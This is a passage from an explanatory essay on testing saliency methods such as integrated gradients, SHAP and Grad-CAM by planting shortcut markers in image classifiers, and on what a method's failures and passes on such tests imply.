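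The theorem is about the worst case, which training might rarely produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. On the three image datasets, integrated gradients, SHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME all did about as well as guessing. But the experiment tested only whether the methods could identify the effect of changing single pixels by up to 10% of their range, which few users want to know about a photograph. It didn't test groups of pixels, although the proof covers them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that it is unsurprising if a simple summary can't capture a very complicated function. It proves a similar limit for much simpler functions with one group of correlated features, and a positive result for methods that assign importance to groups.

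Someone looking for a cheat usually wants to know instead what happens when the marker disappears. Integrated gradients can measure this effect exactly if the baseline is the same image without the marker. Only the marker's pixels then differ from the baseline, so the numbers assigned to them add up to the change in output that the marker causes. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the user is now asking about the baseline itself. But this method requires both versions of the image, and a user who has both could simply run the network on each.

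Axioms and tests are both respectable evidence about a saliency method, but they can disagree. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports that integrated gradients did poorly on ROAR despite satisfying completeness. This doesn't prove that integrated gradients is a bad method, because ROAR tends to give blurry maps better scores. Neither kind of evidence can settle whether the method is good without a network whose answer is known.

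### What failures and passes are worth

Planting a cheat produces a network whose cheat is known, but applying the test's results to other networks assumes that they are similar enough. This assumption matters less when a method fails the test than when it passes because, as with AttributionLab, one failure refutes the claim that the method always works, however artificial the network is.

Most users make the weaker claim that a method usually works. A failure counts heavily against this claim if the planted cheat was easy to find. An opaque marker that stays in one place in the image and decides the answer is about as easy to find as a cheat can be. If a method's maps can't distinguish networks that cheat from ones that don't even then, we have little reason to expect it to do better when the cheat is faint and partial.

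A failure also generalises if the method's formula causes it. Integrated gradients gives zero to any pixel that equals the baseline, in every network. Grad-CAM's averaging step can highlight places that a network ignores, regardless of the photographs used in the test. False alarms on conspicuous marks are likely to generalise too, since a natural tag on an X-ray may stand out as much as a planted one.

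Other failures are weaker evidence against the method. A map that covers only part of the marker may be right, and no map can show a tint clearly. If occlusion misses a marker because the patch was too small, the problem is the choice of patch size, but the failure still matters in practice if someone who didn't know the marker's size would have chosen the same patch.

A pass is weaker evidence because the tested markers are a biased sample. Suppose a method finds 20 out of 20 kinds of planted marker and raises no false alarms. If the planted markers were a random sample of natural cheats, we could be 95% confident that the method would miss at most 14% of natural cheats. But experimenters choose markers that are easy to plant and easy to outline on a mask, and the calculation can't correct for that bias. Passing the randomisation tests as well adds little evidence.

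A pass would be more convincing if the test used natural cheats with proper controls. For the horses' source tags and the leopards' dark edge, researchers could train networks on pictures with and without the feature, paste it onto new images to check whether each network relies on it, and then compare the maps. This test would still favour the methods used to find those cheats, so it should include some found in other ways, for example when a network's accuracy fell at a second hospital.
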